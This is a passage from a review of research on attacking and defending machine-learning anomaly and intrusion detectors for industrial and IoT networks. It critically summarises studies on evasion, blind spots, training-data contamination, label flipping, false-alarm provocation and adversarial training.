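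The figures in the table also combine two versions of each test. One allowed any change within the budget, and the other allowed only changes that varied smoothly over time, between neighbouring frequencies and between antennas. When the attacker had full knowledge, the smoothness constraint cut the success rate from 53.5% to 27.1% on the laboratory data and from 75.4% to 19.3% on the data from homes and offices. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained tests greatly overestimate the real risk. That seems likely, although they haven't checked their constraints against signals sent over the air.

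The networks that identified people were much harder to fool, with average success rates below 18% even at the largest budget. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes attribute this to the difference between the tasks, but some of the gap may come from how success was tested. The activity tests counted any wrong activity as a success, while the identity tests steered the network towards particular wrong people.

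### Regularities that a detector fails to learn

A budget measures how far the altered data is from the original, but even a large change can go unnoticed if it fits what the detector has learned. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) used this idea to diagnose detectors for industrial plants, asking whether a detector had learned three regularities: how each sensor's readings change over time, how different sensors' readings relate to one another, and the mean and spread of each sensor's readings.

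The researchers started with recorded or simulated attacks on water systems and replaced the sensor readings during each attack in three ways. The first was a constant, usually the sensor's average, which has no sudden jumps but is steadier than a real tank level would be. The second was random noise with the right mean and spread, which jumps about more than real readings do. The third was a replay of earlier normal readings, which is realistic except where it begins and ends. If recall stays high, the detector is detecting the loss of the regularity that the replacement broke.

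| What the detector checks | Recall on original attacks | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank-level sensor over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules that link 43 sensor and actuator values | 0.47 | Under 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| One pressure sensor, predicted from its past | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | Under 0.01 |
| Three sensors, each at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

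The first three detectors did surprisingly badly. Their designs all accounted for time, yet none flagged readings that froze for the whole attack, which a human operator would easily spot. Many of the second detector's rules apply only when something happens in the plant, such as a pump starting. When every reading is constant, nothing seems to happen and the detector has nothing to check. That detector was also supposed to compare sensors, but replaying just 4 of the 43 values reduced its recall to about 0.01.

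The fourth detector, an SVM, caught all the constant and noisy readings. To find out why, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it with part of its input missing. When it saw the three sensors at only one moment, one of the constant replacements reduced its recall to zero. When it saw one sensor at two moments, every replacement did. It had to compare readings across both sensors and moments to withstand the tests. Training it only on normal data made no difference, so its robustness didn't come from seeing attacks during training.

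Even the SVM missed a replay of all three sensors, but it caught 77% of the attacks when the tester replayed only two. One trustworthy sensor can therefore be very useful to a defender if the detector compares its readings with the others'.

The four detectors are not quite comparable. The SVM's data came from a simulator with only three sensors, and its perfect recall on the original attacks suggests its task was easier. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the other detectors from their published descriptions and could not reproduce one of them on its original datasets. The fall in recall within each row is therefore better evidence than the differences between rows.

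### Measuring blind spots

Testing a detector with a few kinds of false data can reveal a blind spot but not how many others there are. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) calculate blind spots directly. They consider a system in which an anomaly detector checks data from several sources and a second model uses the same data for a task, such as judging whether a pump needs repair. An attacker controls some of the sources and wants to mislead the second model without triggering the detector.

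Their score, the visibility margin, is the smallest movement in the detector's measurements for each unit of harm to the task. For small changes it is

Γ = the smallest ‖J × b‖ for which u · b = 1.

Here b is the list of changes to the compromised sources, J × b is the resulting change in the detector's measurements, and u · b is the change in the task's result. A low margin means the attacker can do a lot of harm while barely changing the detector's measurements.

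Suppose a heating system uses the average of two thermometers, and the detector checks the difference between them. If only one thermometer is compromised, it has to be wrong by two degrees to move the average by one. That also changes the difference by two degrees, so the margin is 2. If both are compromised and wrong by one degree in the same direction, the average moves by one degree but the difference stays the same. The margin is then 0, and the detector can't catch the change however large it gets. Also comparing the first thermometer with a third, independent one would raise the margin to about 0.89. Chebolu and colleagues prove that adding an independent check can never lower the margin.

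They tested the idea on recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. One of their detectors had a false-positive rate of 3.18% and caught 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. They then examined its blind spots for groups of one to four compromised channels and four tasks, such as judging the condition of the pump or the cooler. For 64.7% of the pairings of group and task, there was a harmful change that the detector couldn't detect, at least to a first approximation. This detector monitored only eight combinations of the rig's 85 summary statistics, and a version that monitored all 85 had no such blind spots.

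A blind spot in this calculation isn't necessarily a successful attack, because larger changes can behave differently and the attacker's budget may be too small. Chebolu and colleagues therefore tested the complete system. Changes chosen with the task in mind caused falsely reassuring results, such as reporting a worn cooler as healthy, in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% to 7.3% for changes chosen only to avoid the detector. The task-aware changes were easier to detect, with a median alarm rate of 49.2% compared with 36.5%, but they still produced more undetected errors in four of five divisions of the data, mainly at small budgets.

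The margin is mainly used to decide which groups of sources to inspect first. Calculating it takes about 85 microseconds, about one-seventieth of the time it takes to search for an attack. In a trial on 680 cases, 94 had a verified failure, meaning a false reassurance that raised no alarm. The table shows the median number of failures each ranking method found across the five divisions.

| Cases ranked by | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
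|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closeness to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Sensitivity of the task alone | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Visibility margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The margin's lead over random order after ten checks is probably slightly overstated. About one case in seven had a failure, so random order should find one or two in ten checks on average. The third method, which doesn't use the detector and ranks cases by how easily the sources can sway the task, did about as well as the margin. But the margin also shows which changes the detector monitors poorly, so the operator knows what to fix.

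The margin is useful for little more than ranking cases. Across all the attacks and operating conditions on the hydraulic rig, it had almost no correlation with the harm done (−0.075), and Chebolu and colleagues warn against treating it as a probability of failure. Most of their tests assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, but changes computed on substitute models kept between about a third and all of their typical effect. Keeping the detector secret may therefore offer limited protection against an attacker who already controls the sources.

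Chebolu and colleagues also used the method to choose additional checks for a system that predicts crop yields from rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, fertiliser and acreage. The original detector had harmful blind spots for 6 of the 31 possible groups of compromised sources. Adding a direct check of the fertiliser figures reduced the number of groups with blind spots to 2, and checking acreage as well reduced it to 0.

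## What happens when the attacker corrupts training data or provokes false alarms?

The simulated attackers so far try to get past a detector trained on sound data. An attacker could instead corrupt that data so that the detector learns to treat attacks as normal. An attacker could also provoke so many false alarms that people stop relying on the detector, which is the aim of the disruptive attack Hasan and colleagues describe. A test that only counts how many attacks get past a properly trained detector measures neither kind of harm.

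### Attacks in the normal data

An anomaly detector learns from data that is supposed to contain no attacks. On an IoT network, this data often comes from a gateway already in use, and some of the devices behind it may already be infected. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) raises this problem and cites a Nokia report that puts the infection rate in residential networks at 2% per month. Mistakes can also contaminate the data, such as recording the wrong start time for a known attack.

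*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of contamination on 11 anomaly detectors. It uses SWaT, a public dataset from a water-treatment testbed. Each record holds 44 sensor and actuator values, and the clean training pool has about 277,000 normal records.

They contaminated this pool in three ways. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records as if they were normal. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise slightly changes the values in some of the normal records. The number of added or changed records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean pool, so each detector was tested 12 times. The table shows nine of the detectors.

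| Detector | What it examines | F1, clean training data | F1, worst of the 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive records | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around the 20 nearest records | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to the 10 nearest records | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Plain autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
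| Nearest-neighbour detector | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Departure from the main correlations | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram detector | How rare each value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At the lowest level of random injection, 1% contamination, four of the five best detectors on clean data lost about half their F1 or more. F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 for local outlier factor, and from 0.881 to about 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that rebuilds sequences instead of single records. The plain autoencoder declined gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%. About 12% of the test records were attacks, so a program that flagged every record would have had an F1 of about 0.22. The three detectors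 that rely on nearby records did no better than that in their worst tests.

The steadier detectors missed more attacks even after clean training. The isolation forest lost nothing in F1, but it missed 42% of attacks, compared with 14% for local outlier factor. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal component analysis and the one-class SVM as a compromise. Both train quickly and lost less than 0.07 in F1, although they missed about 30% of attacks to begin with.

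Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the test was mild. The noise's standard deviation was 0.15 times that of the measurement, which adds about 2% to the variance of the values it changes. Even when 10% of the records are changed, the variance of the whole pool rises by only about 0.2%. A sensor that reads too high for weeks could do much more damage.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low levels, but the harm became severe for some detectors at 10%. The targeting was no longer very selective at that level, because a 10% injection uses almost three quarters of the roughly 38,000 attack records in the training portion of the dataset.

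### Why a few bad neighbours matter

Suppose a tank normally holds between 500 and 800 millimetres of water, and an attack raises the level to 1,000. A detector that scores each reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training reading gives the 1,000 reading a score of at least 200. If the training data includes five readings between 995 and 1,005 from an earlier attack, the score drops to 5 or less. The score is just as low whether the data also contains a thousand normal readings or a million, because it depends only on the nearest five.

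Local outlier factor has the same weakness. A few dozen similar attack records form a dense group of their own, and a new attack that lands among them looks as normal as its neighbours.

A detector that summarizes all the data is harder to shift. If 10,000 normal readings average 650, adding five readings of 1,000 raises the average by less than 0.2. The isolation forest is protected by its small samples. Each tree is trained on only 256 records, so with 1% contamination, two or three would be attack records, too few to make an attack look common.

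This explanation doesn't apply to the LSTM autoencoder, which doesn't compare records with their neighbours. It may be large enough to learn to reconstruct the attack records added to its training data. Its results are also less certain, because those records could come from the same period as its test data.

The test probably exaggerates the effect on the neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues divided the individual records at random, so one moment of an attack could go into the training data and the next into the test data. An injected record may therefore have a near-duplicate in the test data. A new attack that looked different from the injected records would benefit much less.

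However, they chose a new threshold after each contamination, using clean, correctly labeled data. An operator who doesn't know the training data is contaminated is unlikely to have such data, and a badly chosen threshold would add to the losses.

### From water treatment to IoT traffic

SWaT records a physical process in which pumps, valves and tank levels follow one another in a regular pattern. Traffic and signal strength in a mixed collection of IoT devices are less regular. Neighbour-based detectors should have the same weakness on IoT data, since they do the same calculation whatever the columns contain. But there is no reason to expect the same F1 scores, or even the same ranking of the other detectors.

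Results on IoT traffic support both points. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) contaminated ten datasets, including the IoT traffic of CICIoT2023, and then tried to remove the contamination. On the IoT data, cleaning raised the average F1 of local outlier factor from 0.22 to 0.56 and left the autoencoder at 0.73. It also raised the isolation forest from 0.39 to 0.53, so contamination apparently harmed that detector here, although it had not on SWaT.

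One method for cleaning training data trains an autoencoder for ten rounds and records how closely it reproduces each record after each round. This similarity tends to fluctuate more for attacks than for normal records, and an isolation forest removes the records with unusual fluctuations. The method becomes less reliable once contamination exceeds about 23%. It also removes up to 10% of the normal records, even from clean data. On an IoT network, these could include rare but legitimate events, such as a monthly software update, which the detector would then flag.

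Kamiguchi and Nishio measured how contaminated training data affects Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map normal traffic into a small sphere and flags whatever falls outside. With 10% contamination, its F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.925 on ToN_IoT, a dataset of IoT traffic, and from 0.876 to 0.590 on IDS2018, which covers general network traffic. The loss on ToN_IoT is larger than it looks because about three quarters of that dataset is attack traffic. If the test data has the same mix, flagging all traffic as attacks would give an F1 of about 0.87.

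Their defence relies on most gateways being uninfected. In a simulation with 100 gateways, each gateway trains its own copy of the detector, and a server combines the copies. The server sorts the copies into two groups by their distance from the shared detector and leaves out the more distant group. This raised F1 to 0.969 on ToN_IoT and 0.823 on IDS2018.

These are the best scores reached at any point during training, and an operator wouldn't have the labels needed to find that point. The server also always discards one group, even if every gateway is clean, so a gateway with unusual but harmless devices could lose its influence on what counts as normal.

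### Wrong labels

An attacker can corrupt a supervised classifier by changing only the labels in its training data. This requires access to the labelling process. *BRFID* (2026), which covers general network traffic, gives the example of an insider or a compromised participant when several organisations train a detector together. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that some detectors store old examples and reuse them at every update, so one corruption affects all later versions.

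Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues, in *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, changed labels in an IoT dataset and trained an SVM on the result. In one version of the test, accuracy fell from 99% to 89% with 10% of the labels changed, and to 48% with half of them changed. Recall fell just as far, but precision stayed at 98% or 99%, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the problem. Precision stayed high because attacks greatly outnumbered harmless cases in this dataset. Most of the changed labels therefore marked attacks as harmless, and there was little harmless traffic to flag by mistake.

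The damage can also be selective. When the researchers changed only the labels of reconnaissance attacks, in which an intruder probes a network for weaknesses, the classifier's additional mistakes were mostly on those attacks.

One way to repair false labels is to compare each label with those of similar records and correct the ones that disagree. Abrishami and colleagues tried this with ten neighbours after changing 30% of the labels at random. On average, the repair missed about 120 attacks falsely labelled "harmless" and wrongly relabelled about 380 other attacks as harmless. Like the neighbour-based detectors, it fails because the neighbours may be corrupt too.

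*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compared label changes with three other kinds of corruption on three IoT datasets. Label changes did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a deep neural network were affected most, while random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, were more stable. Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the labels they changed, so the 40% figure can't be compared with those for the SVM.

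In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested classifiers that keep learning as IoT traffic arrives. Some seemed unaffected by wrong labels. A single decision tree had an accuracy of 0.942 both on clean data and with 40% of the labels changed, probably because it had learned nothing that the wrong labels could spoil. Its accuracy, precision and F1 all match those of a program that always predicts the more common class.

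The defence was a form of adversarial training that adds a second copy of each batch of training data, altered as in the attack. With this defence, one classifier reached an F1 of 0.904 when every training label was wrong, but only 0.124 when every label was right. This is probably because there were only two labels, so changing a wrong label makes it right, and the defence repairs fully corrupted data but corrupts clean data.

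### Harmless messages that look like attacks

An attacker can provoke false alarms without access to the training data. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) simulates an attacker who controls one authorised device on an industrial network. The device sends valid messages with ordinary sensor readings but a slightly unusual form. The messages use MQTT, a protocol many IoT devices use to publish readings through a central server.

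Ahsan and Liu recorded about 83,000 such messages on a laboratory network of two computers and gave them to four published neural-network detectors. All four had classified every ordinary MQTT message in their test data correctly. One classed 80.19% of the altered messages as attacks, and the other three classed all of them as attacks. Three of the four detectors made over 90% of these errors with high confidence, so ignoring uncertain alarms would barely help.

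The training data partly explains this. About a fifth of its harmless packets used MQTT, but none of its attacks did. The detectors learned what typical MQTT traffic looks like, but had no examples showing how much it can vary. On two distance measures, the altered messages were about five times as far from ordinary MQTT messages as the real attacks were.

Some of that distance may be due to the laboratory network, since the ordinary messages came from a different set-up. Sending unaltered messages over the same two computers would show how much of it is.

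Ahsan and Liu then retrained the detectors with some of the altered messages labelled as harmless, using 5, 10 or 25 for every 100 ordinary MQTT messages. This corrected the errors, but the side effects varied.

| Detector | Altered messages classed as attacks, before | Accuracy on original data, before | Accuracy on original data, after | Correct on a new set of altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
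| DCNNBiLSTM | 80.19% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 100% | 97% | 97% | 34.7% |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | 100% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 100% | 97% | About 52% | – |

DCNNBiLSTM's recall fell sharply for some attacks, even though its overall accuracy changed little. In the version retrained with 10 altered messages per 100, recall fell from 51% to 0% for port scans and from 92% to 19% for SQL injection, an attack on databases. These drops had little effect on overall accuracy because most of the test data is harmless traffic, for which recall stayed at 100%.

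However, these are mostly errors in naming the attack. The retrained detector classed port scans as a type of flooding attack and most SQL injections as password attacks, but it would still have raised an alarm. Recall for password attacks rose from 14% to 89%, because the original detector had mislabelled most of them as SQL injection. The zeros therefore overstate the trade-off if the detector only has to raise an alarm, but the trade-off is serious if the response depends on the type of attack.

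### What false alarms cost

Someone has to check each alarm, and larger organisations employ analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) to do so. Ahsan and Liu modelled a team that can check 120 alarms an hour and receives 115 to 119. As the share of false alarms rose to about 16%, the waiting time for genuine ones rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day.

The paper describes these figures as cumulative, meaning added up over all the genuine alarms. The team receives about 2,800 alarms a day, so the two-hour increase is about three seconds per alarm. The paper also calls the figures averages, but a team that almost always keeps up with its work could hardly have an average backlog of nine hours.

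The model may still underestimate the problem, because it keeps the total number of alarms constant and lets false ones replace genuine ones. Suppose instead that 20 false alarms an hour are added to 117 genuine ones. The team then falls behind by 17 alarms an hour, and an eight-hour shift ends with 136 unchecked, which is more than an hour's work.

False alarms also reduce analysts' attention. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied analysts' views of security alarms and links this problem to "alarm burnout". It recommends alarms that analysts can interpret and act on quickly. However, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) argues from interviews that false positives have no significant effect on a security operations centre's work. Both studies rely on what staff said about their everyday work, which may not include an attacker who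 provokes alarms on purpose.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which 12 employees judged real alarms from their own security operations centre. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. An error rate of one in six is a problem even without an attacker, and a detector that mislabels a port scan as a flood would give analysts a misleading starting point.

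Automatic responses avoid the queue, but they can disconnect a working sensor, as in Korkmaz and colleagues' system. In Ahsan and Liu's scenario, disconnecting the device would be correct, because the device sending the harmless messages belongs to the attacker. An analyst who looked only at the message would dismiss the alarm and leave the device connected.

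## Does training on simulated attacks make a detector more robust?

Training a detector on altered attacks usually helps it catch other attacks altered in the same way. There is much less evidence that it helps against new kinds of alteration, and it can reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic. The standard method, adversarial training, is to alter known attacks so that they deceive the detector, then train the detector on them with their correct labels.

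### How adversarial training works

Suppose a detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5 gives a recorded flood a score of 0.9. The defender uses a gradient test to find a change within the perturbation budget that lowers the score to 0.3. The defender then adds the altered flood to the training data, still labelled as an attack, and adjusts the detector until it gives the altered flood a high score. The adjusted detector may have new weak points, so the defender repeats the process many times.

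Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, give the usual formula:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

x is a training example, y is its correct label, f is the detector with parameters θ, and L measures how wrong the detector's answer is. The inner part finds the change δ, within the budget ε, that makes L largest. The outer part then chooses the θ that keeps the average of L low under these changes.

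If the repeated search takes ten gradient steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the search. Nasir and colleagues add a measure of how strongly each layer of a neural network reacts to altered inputs, so that training can concentrate on the most sensitive layers. Their network was 95.01% accurate on unaltered traffic from UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset, and the extra measurements added 18% to the computation.

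It takes less computation to alter the attacks once and add them to the training data. But those attacks target an earlier version of the detector, or a different detector, so the finished one may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

How robust a detector appears therefore depends heavily on the test. The easiest test uses the same alteration methods as the training data. A harder test uses a method that the defender left out of training, and an even harder one uses an adaptive attack, which is designed against the finished detector with its defences in place.

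Few studies of industrial IoT networks run any of these tests. Singhal and Kumar (2026), in *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, reviewed 150 studies and found that researchers examine robustness much less rigorously than ordinary detection performance. The clearest gain from adversarial training in their comparison table comes from image recognition. On handwritten digits, it raised a neural network's score under the gradient test PGD from 87.3% to 98.4%, but required a very large amount of computation. This result is encouraging for adversarial training but provides little evidence of how well it works on network traffic.

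### A defence with four parts

*Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* (Le, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training as part of a larger defence. The study used two datasets, RT_IOT2022 for IoT traffic and Web_IDS23 for attacks on websites. Two of its four detectors, XGBoost and LightGBM, combine decision trees. The other two are neural networks: TabNet, which selects which inputs to focus on, and a residual MLP, a plain network with shortcuts between its layers.

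The defence trains five copies of the detector on altered examples, smooths the inputs with a filter, averages the copies' outputs, and lowers the detector's confidence when an isolation forest flags an input as unusual. Le and colleagues tested it against two kinds of random noise, missing inputs, swapped inputs, and the gradient-based attacks FGSM and PGD. The table shows how often each detector correctly identified the type of traffic, with the results under attack averaged over all six tests.

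| Dataset | Detector | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT_IOT2022 | XGBoost | 99.5% | 77.5% | 56.2% | 77.1% |
| RT_IOT2022 | LightGBM | 99.5% | 77.7% | 45.1% | 77.0% |
| RT_IOT2022 | Residual MLP | 98.7% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| RT_IOT2022 | TabNet | 97.9% | 76.7% | 91.1% | 76.5% |
| Web_IDS23 | XGBoost | 98.3% | 55.9% | 41.1% | 54.5% |
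| Web_IDS23 | LightGBM | 44.7% | 55.3% | 18.7% | 51.9% |
| Web_IDS23 | Residual MLP | 97.8% | 96.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| Web_IDS23 | TabNet | 88.7% | 54.2% | 48.3% | 53.1% |

Training on simulated attacks made the residual MLP more robust on both datasets, and it lost at most 1.5 percentage points on clean traffic. On Web_IDS23, LightGBM improved on both attacked and clean traffic, but from a very low starting point. On RT_IOT2022, TabNet got worse on both kinds of traffic.

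For XGBoost on RT_IOT2022, training on simulated attacks improved results under attack slightly less than it worsened them on clean traffic. If all errors count equally, this training reduces total errors only when more than half of all inputs have been altered, which would be very unusual for a network. For the residual MLP on the same data, the break-even point is about a fifth of inputs.

Several of the defended detectors were about equally accurate on clean and altered inputs. This does not by itself show robustness, because a detector that gave the same answer to every input would also be equally accurate on both. On RT_IOT2022, the defended tree-based detectors and TabNet had F1 scores near zero for several types of traffic, so their accuracy of about 77% may be little more than the most common type's share of the traffic. Le and colleagues warn against judging a defence by the gap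 between clean and attacked accuracy. By that measure, the residual MLP improved least on both datasets, although it had the best results.

Testing the parts of the defence separately showed that most of the benefit came from adversarial training and from combining several copies. With adversarial training alone, XGBoost lost almost no accuracy on clean Web_IDS23 traffic and was about 92% accurate on altered traffic, compared with about 54% with the full defence.

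The median filter reduced accuracy the most. It replaces each input with the median of that input and its neighbours in the table, which makes sense for pixels in a photograph but not for a packet count listed between a duration and a port number. In one test on RT_IOT2022, turning the filter on reduced accuracy from about 99% to 78%, almost the same drop as the full defence caused in the tree-based detectors.

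The isolation forest can't have improved accuracy. When it flags an input, the system multiplies the probability of every traffic type by 0.6 and adds the same small amount to each. The most likely type stays the same, so only the detector's confidence changes.

Le and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against XGBoost and the residual MLP with the full defence in place, and these did only slightly more harm than the standard attacks. This is good evidence that the defence works for the residual MLP, but weaker evidence for XGBoost, because a detector that barely responds to its inputs is hard to fool by changing them. Le and colleagues don't report adaptive attacks on XGBoost with adversarial training alone, the version that most needs this test. They also don't list the alteration methods used in training, so it isn't clear whether any of the six tests used a method that was absent from training.

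Training the full defence on only 5% of Web_IDS23 took about an hour for XGBoost and about three hours for TabNet. The defence added little time to classifying traffic. A defender could therefore train the detector on a powerful computer and install it on a gateway, though retraining it after every network change would be inconvenient.

### Attacks designed for another detector

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight methods to alter attacks to deceive one substitute neural network, then tested the altered attacks on all fifteen detectors in the study. This transfer test used about 6.3 million traffic records from IoT and ordinary networks.

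Many of the altered attacks also evaded detectors they were not designed against. The random forest caught 97% of ordinary attacks, but only 65% of a test set with 230,879 ordinary and 205,224 altered ones, which implies that it caught only about 29% of the altered attacks. By the same calculation, LightGBM caught about 75%, the most of the fifteen detectors.

Alatawi then compared three defences: an ensemble that combines the outputs of several different detectors, adversarial training, and an ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM detectors. The table shows how often altered attacks passed as normal traffic, on average and for four of the eight methods. CW∞ is a version of the Carlini–Wagner test that limits the largest single change, and ZOO estimates gradients from a detector's outputs.

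| Defence | Average | PGD | FGSM | CW∞ | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | – | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 52% to 60% | 98% | 95% | 9% | – |
| Adversarial training | 25% | 5% | 3% | 39% | 44% |
| Both | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The summary of the paper gives the undefended average as 41%, but the results section gives 56%, which agrees with the recall figures.

An ensemble on its own was no better than a typical single detector. Combining detectors helps only if they make different mistakes, and PGD and FGSM evidently exploited weaknesses that most of the detectors shared. Of the earlier studies that Alatawi summarizes, one found that ensembles had no advantage over single detectors, and another found that they were more robust.

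Adversarial training almost eliminated successful PGD and FGSM attacks, but the detectors remained fairly vulnerable to CW∞ and ZOO, even though they were trained on examples of both. A defender who tested only PGD and FGSM, the two most popular methods, would have greatly overestimated the detectors' robustness.

Combining the two defences gave the best result, but the ensemble added less than the table suggests. The 25% is an average over all the adversarially trained detectors, including some weak ones, while the combined defence uses only LightGBM, the best of them. Adversarially trained LightGBM scored 0.95 by itself and 0.98 as an ensemble on Alatawi's overall index, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with both accuracy and resistance to evasion.

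The defended detectors also had an easy test because their training and test attacks came from the same eight methods, with the same settings and substitute network. Alatawi trained another classifier to tell which method had altered an attack. It was right 97% of the time, with an F1 score of 1.00 for four of the methods, so the methods evidently leave recognizable marks. A detector could learn those marks, score very well here and still miss attacks altered by a different method. The obvious next tests are to leave each method out of training in turn and to generate new attacks against the defended ensemble itself.

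### Some kinds of attack are easier to hide

Small changes to the inputs also hide some types of attack much better than others. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* examines these differences in undefended detectors, which shows where adversarial training would need to improve detection most. The study used about 1.2 million records from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of harmless IoT traffic and 11 types of attack. It compared a random forest with two neural networks, an LSTM and one that the paper calls a CNN, although its layers are fully connected.

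| Detector | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 51.3% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

The random forest was the most accurate detector on clean traffic, but its performance fell sharply after the smallest change. The attack on it was also the weaker form. A forest has no usable gradient, so the researchers had to transfer changes designed for the "CNN". About 27% of the test traffic was harmless, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have had nearly the same accuracy and F1 score (about 0.11) as the forest under attack.

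The researchers attribute the forest's collapse to the sharp cut-offs in decision trees, which are probably part of the explanation, but the inputs also included timestamps and flow identifiers. In a staged dataset, where each attack runs at a set time, a forest can learn to recognize attacks by their timestamps, and a small change to the timestamp then removes its most useful feature. An attacker can't change the time at which the gateway records a packet, so the collapse may be weaker evidence about real attacks than it seems.

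Brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries many passwords, were the hardest to hide. The detectors' F1 score for these attacks fell by as little as 0.04%, while the score for reconnaissance attacks fell by up to 78%. The study recommends adversarial training for reconnaissance before relying on these detectors to catch it. The neural networks' F1 score fell most for harmless traffic, to about 0.2 under the largest FGSM changes. The researchers altered this traffic too, which an attacker might do to provoke false alarms but has no reason to do when trying to hide.

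The study provides no useful evidence about spoofing because its only spoofing category, ARP spoofing, had a single test example. Adversarial training wouldn't fix the shortage of examples, because altering a handful of recorded attacks many times still gives the detector only a handful of attacks to learn from.

The three studies differ on which detector is most robust. LightGBM resisted altered attacks best among Alatawi's fifteen detectors, but it had the lowest accuracy under attack on both datasets among the four that Le and colleagues tested. The studies used different data, budgets and ways of altering attacks, so a defender probably can't choose a detector from a published ranking and has to test it on the network's own traffic.

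### Training on stealthy false data

Defenders can also train a detector on simulated attacks not optimized against it. Albarrak, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Deep Autoencoders and Random Forest Framework*, did this with false sensor readings, which they created by altering some of the normal records in ToN_IoT. They added noise, drifts and spikes, replayed values, and changed control data. In the stealthy version, they limited the size of each change according to the sensor's normal variation. These injected anomalies made up at most 20% of the attacks, and the rest were the dataset's original attacks.

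Their detector combines a random forest with an autoencoder, and a third model, logistic regression, weighs the evidence from both.

| Detector | False data | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Basic | 97.40% | 0.42% | 0.975 |
| Random forest | Stealthy | 83.08% | 0.22% | 0.902 |
| Combined detector | Stealthy | 88.25% | 0.49% | 0.926 |

The combined detector's detection rate was 5.17 percentage points higher than the random forest's, but its false-positive rate was more than twice as high. With 100 attacks among 10,000 harmless records, it would catch about 5 more attacks and raise 27 more false alarms.

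Albarrak and colleagues used the same generator for the training and test attacks. They divided the data first and ran the generator separately on each part, which prevents the same altered record from appearing in both. But both parts used the same five kinds of change with the same size limits, so the results measure how well the detector recognizes new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on, not how well it would handle a sixth kind.

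Even the familiar attacks were probably much harder to catch than the overall recall suggests. With basic false data, the random forest missed only 2.6% of all attacks, so the original attacks must be fairly easy to catch. If the original attacks missed by the combined detector were also at most 2.6% of all attacks, and if injected stealthy attacks made up the full 20%, the detector missed between 46% and 59% of the injected ones. The random forest alone would have missed between 72% and 85% of them. Albarrak and colleagues don't score the injected attacks separately, but they call the overall detection rate insufficient for reliable use.

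It is unclear how much training on stealthy attacks helped, because the study doesn't compare the detector with one trained without them. The improvement from 83.08% to 88.25% comes from adding the autoencoder and logistic regression. Both versions classify each record separately, so neither can track a slow change over time. The simulated drift also alters records individually, so it is a poor test of an attacker who raises a reading slightly every hour.

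### Checking the reasons for a decision

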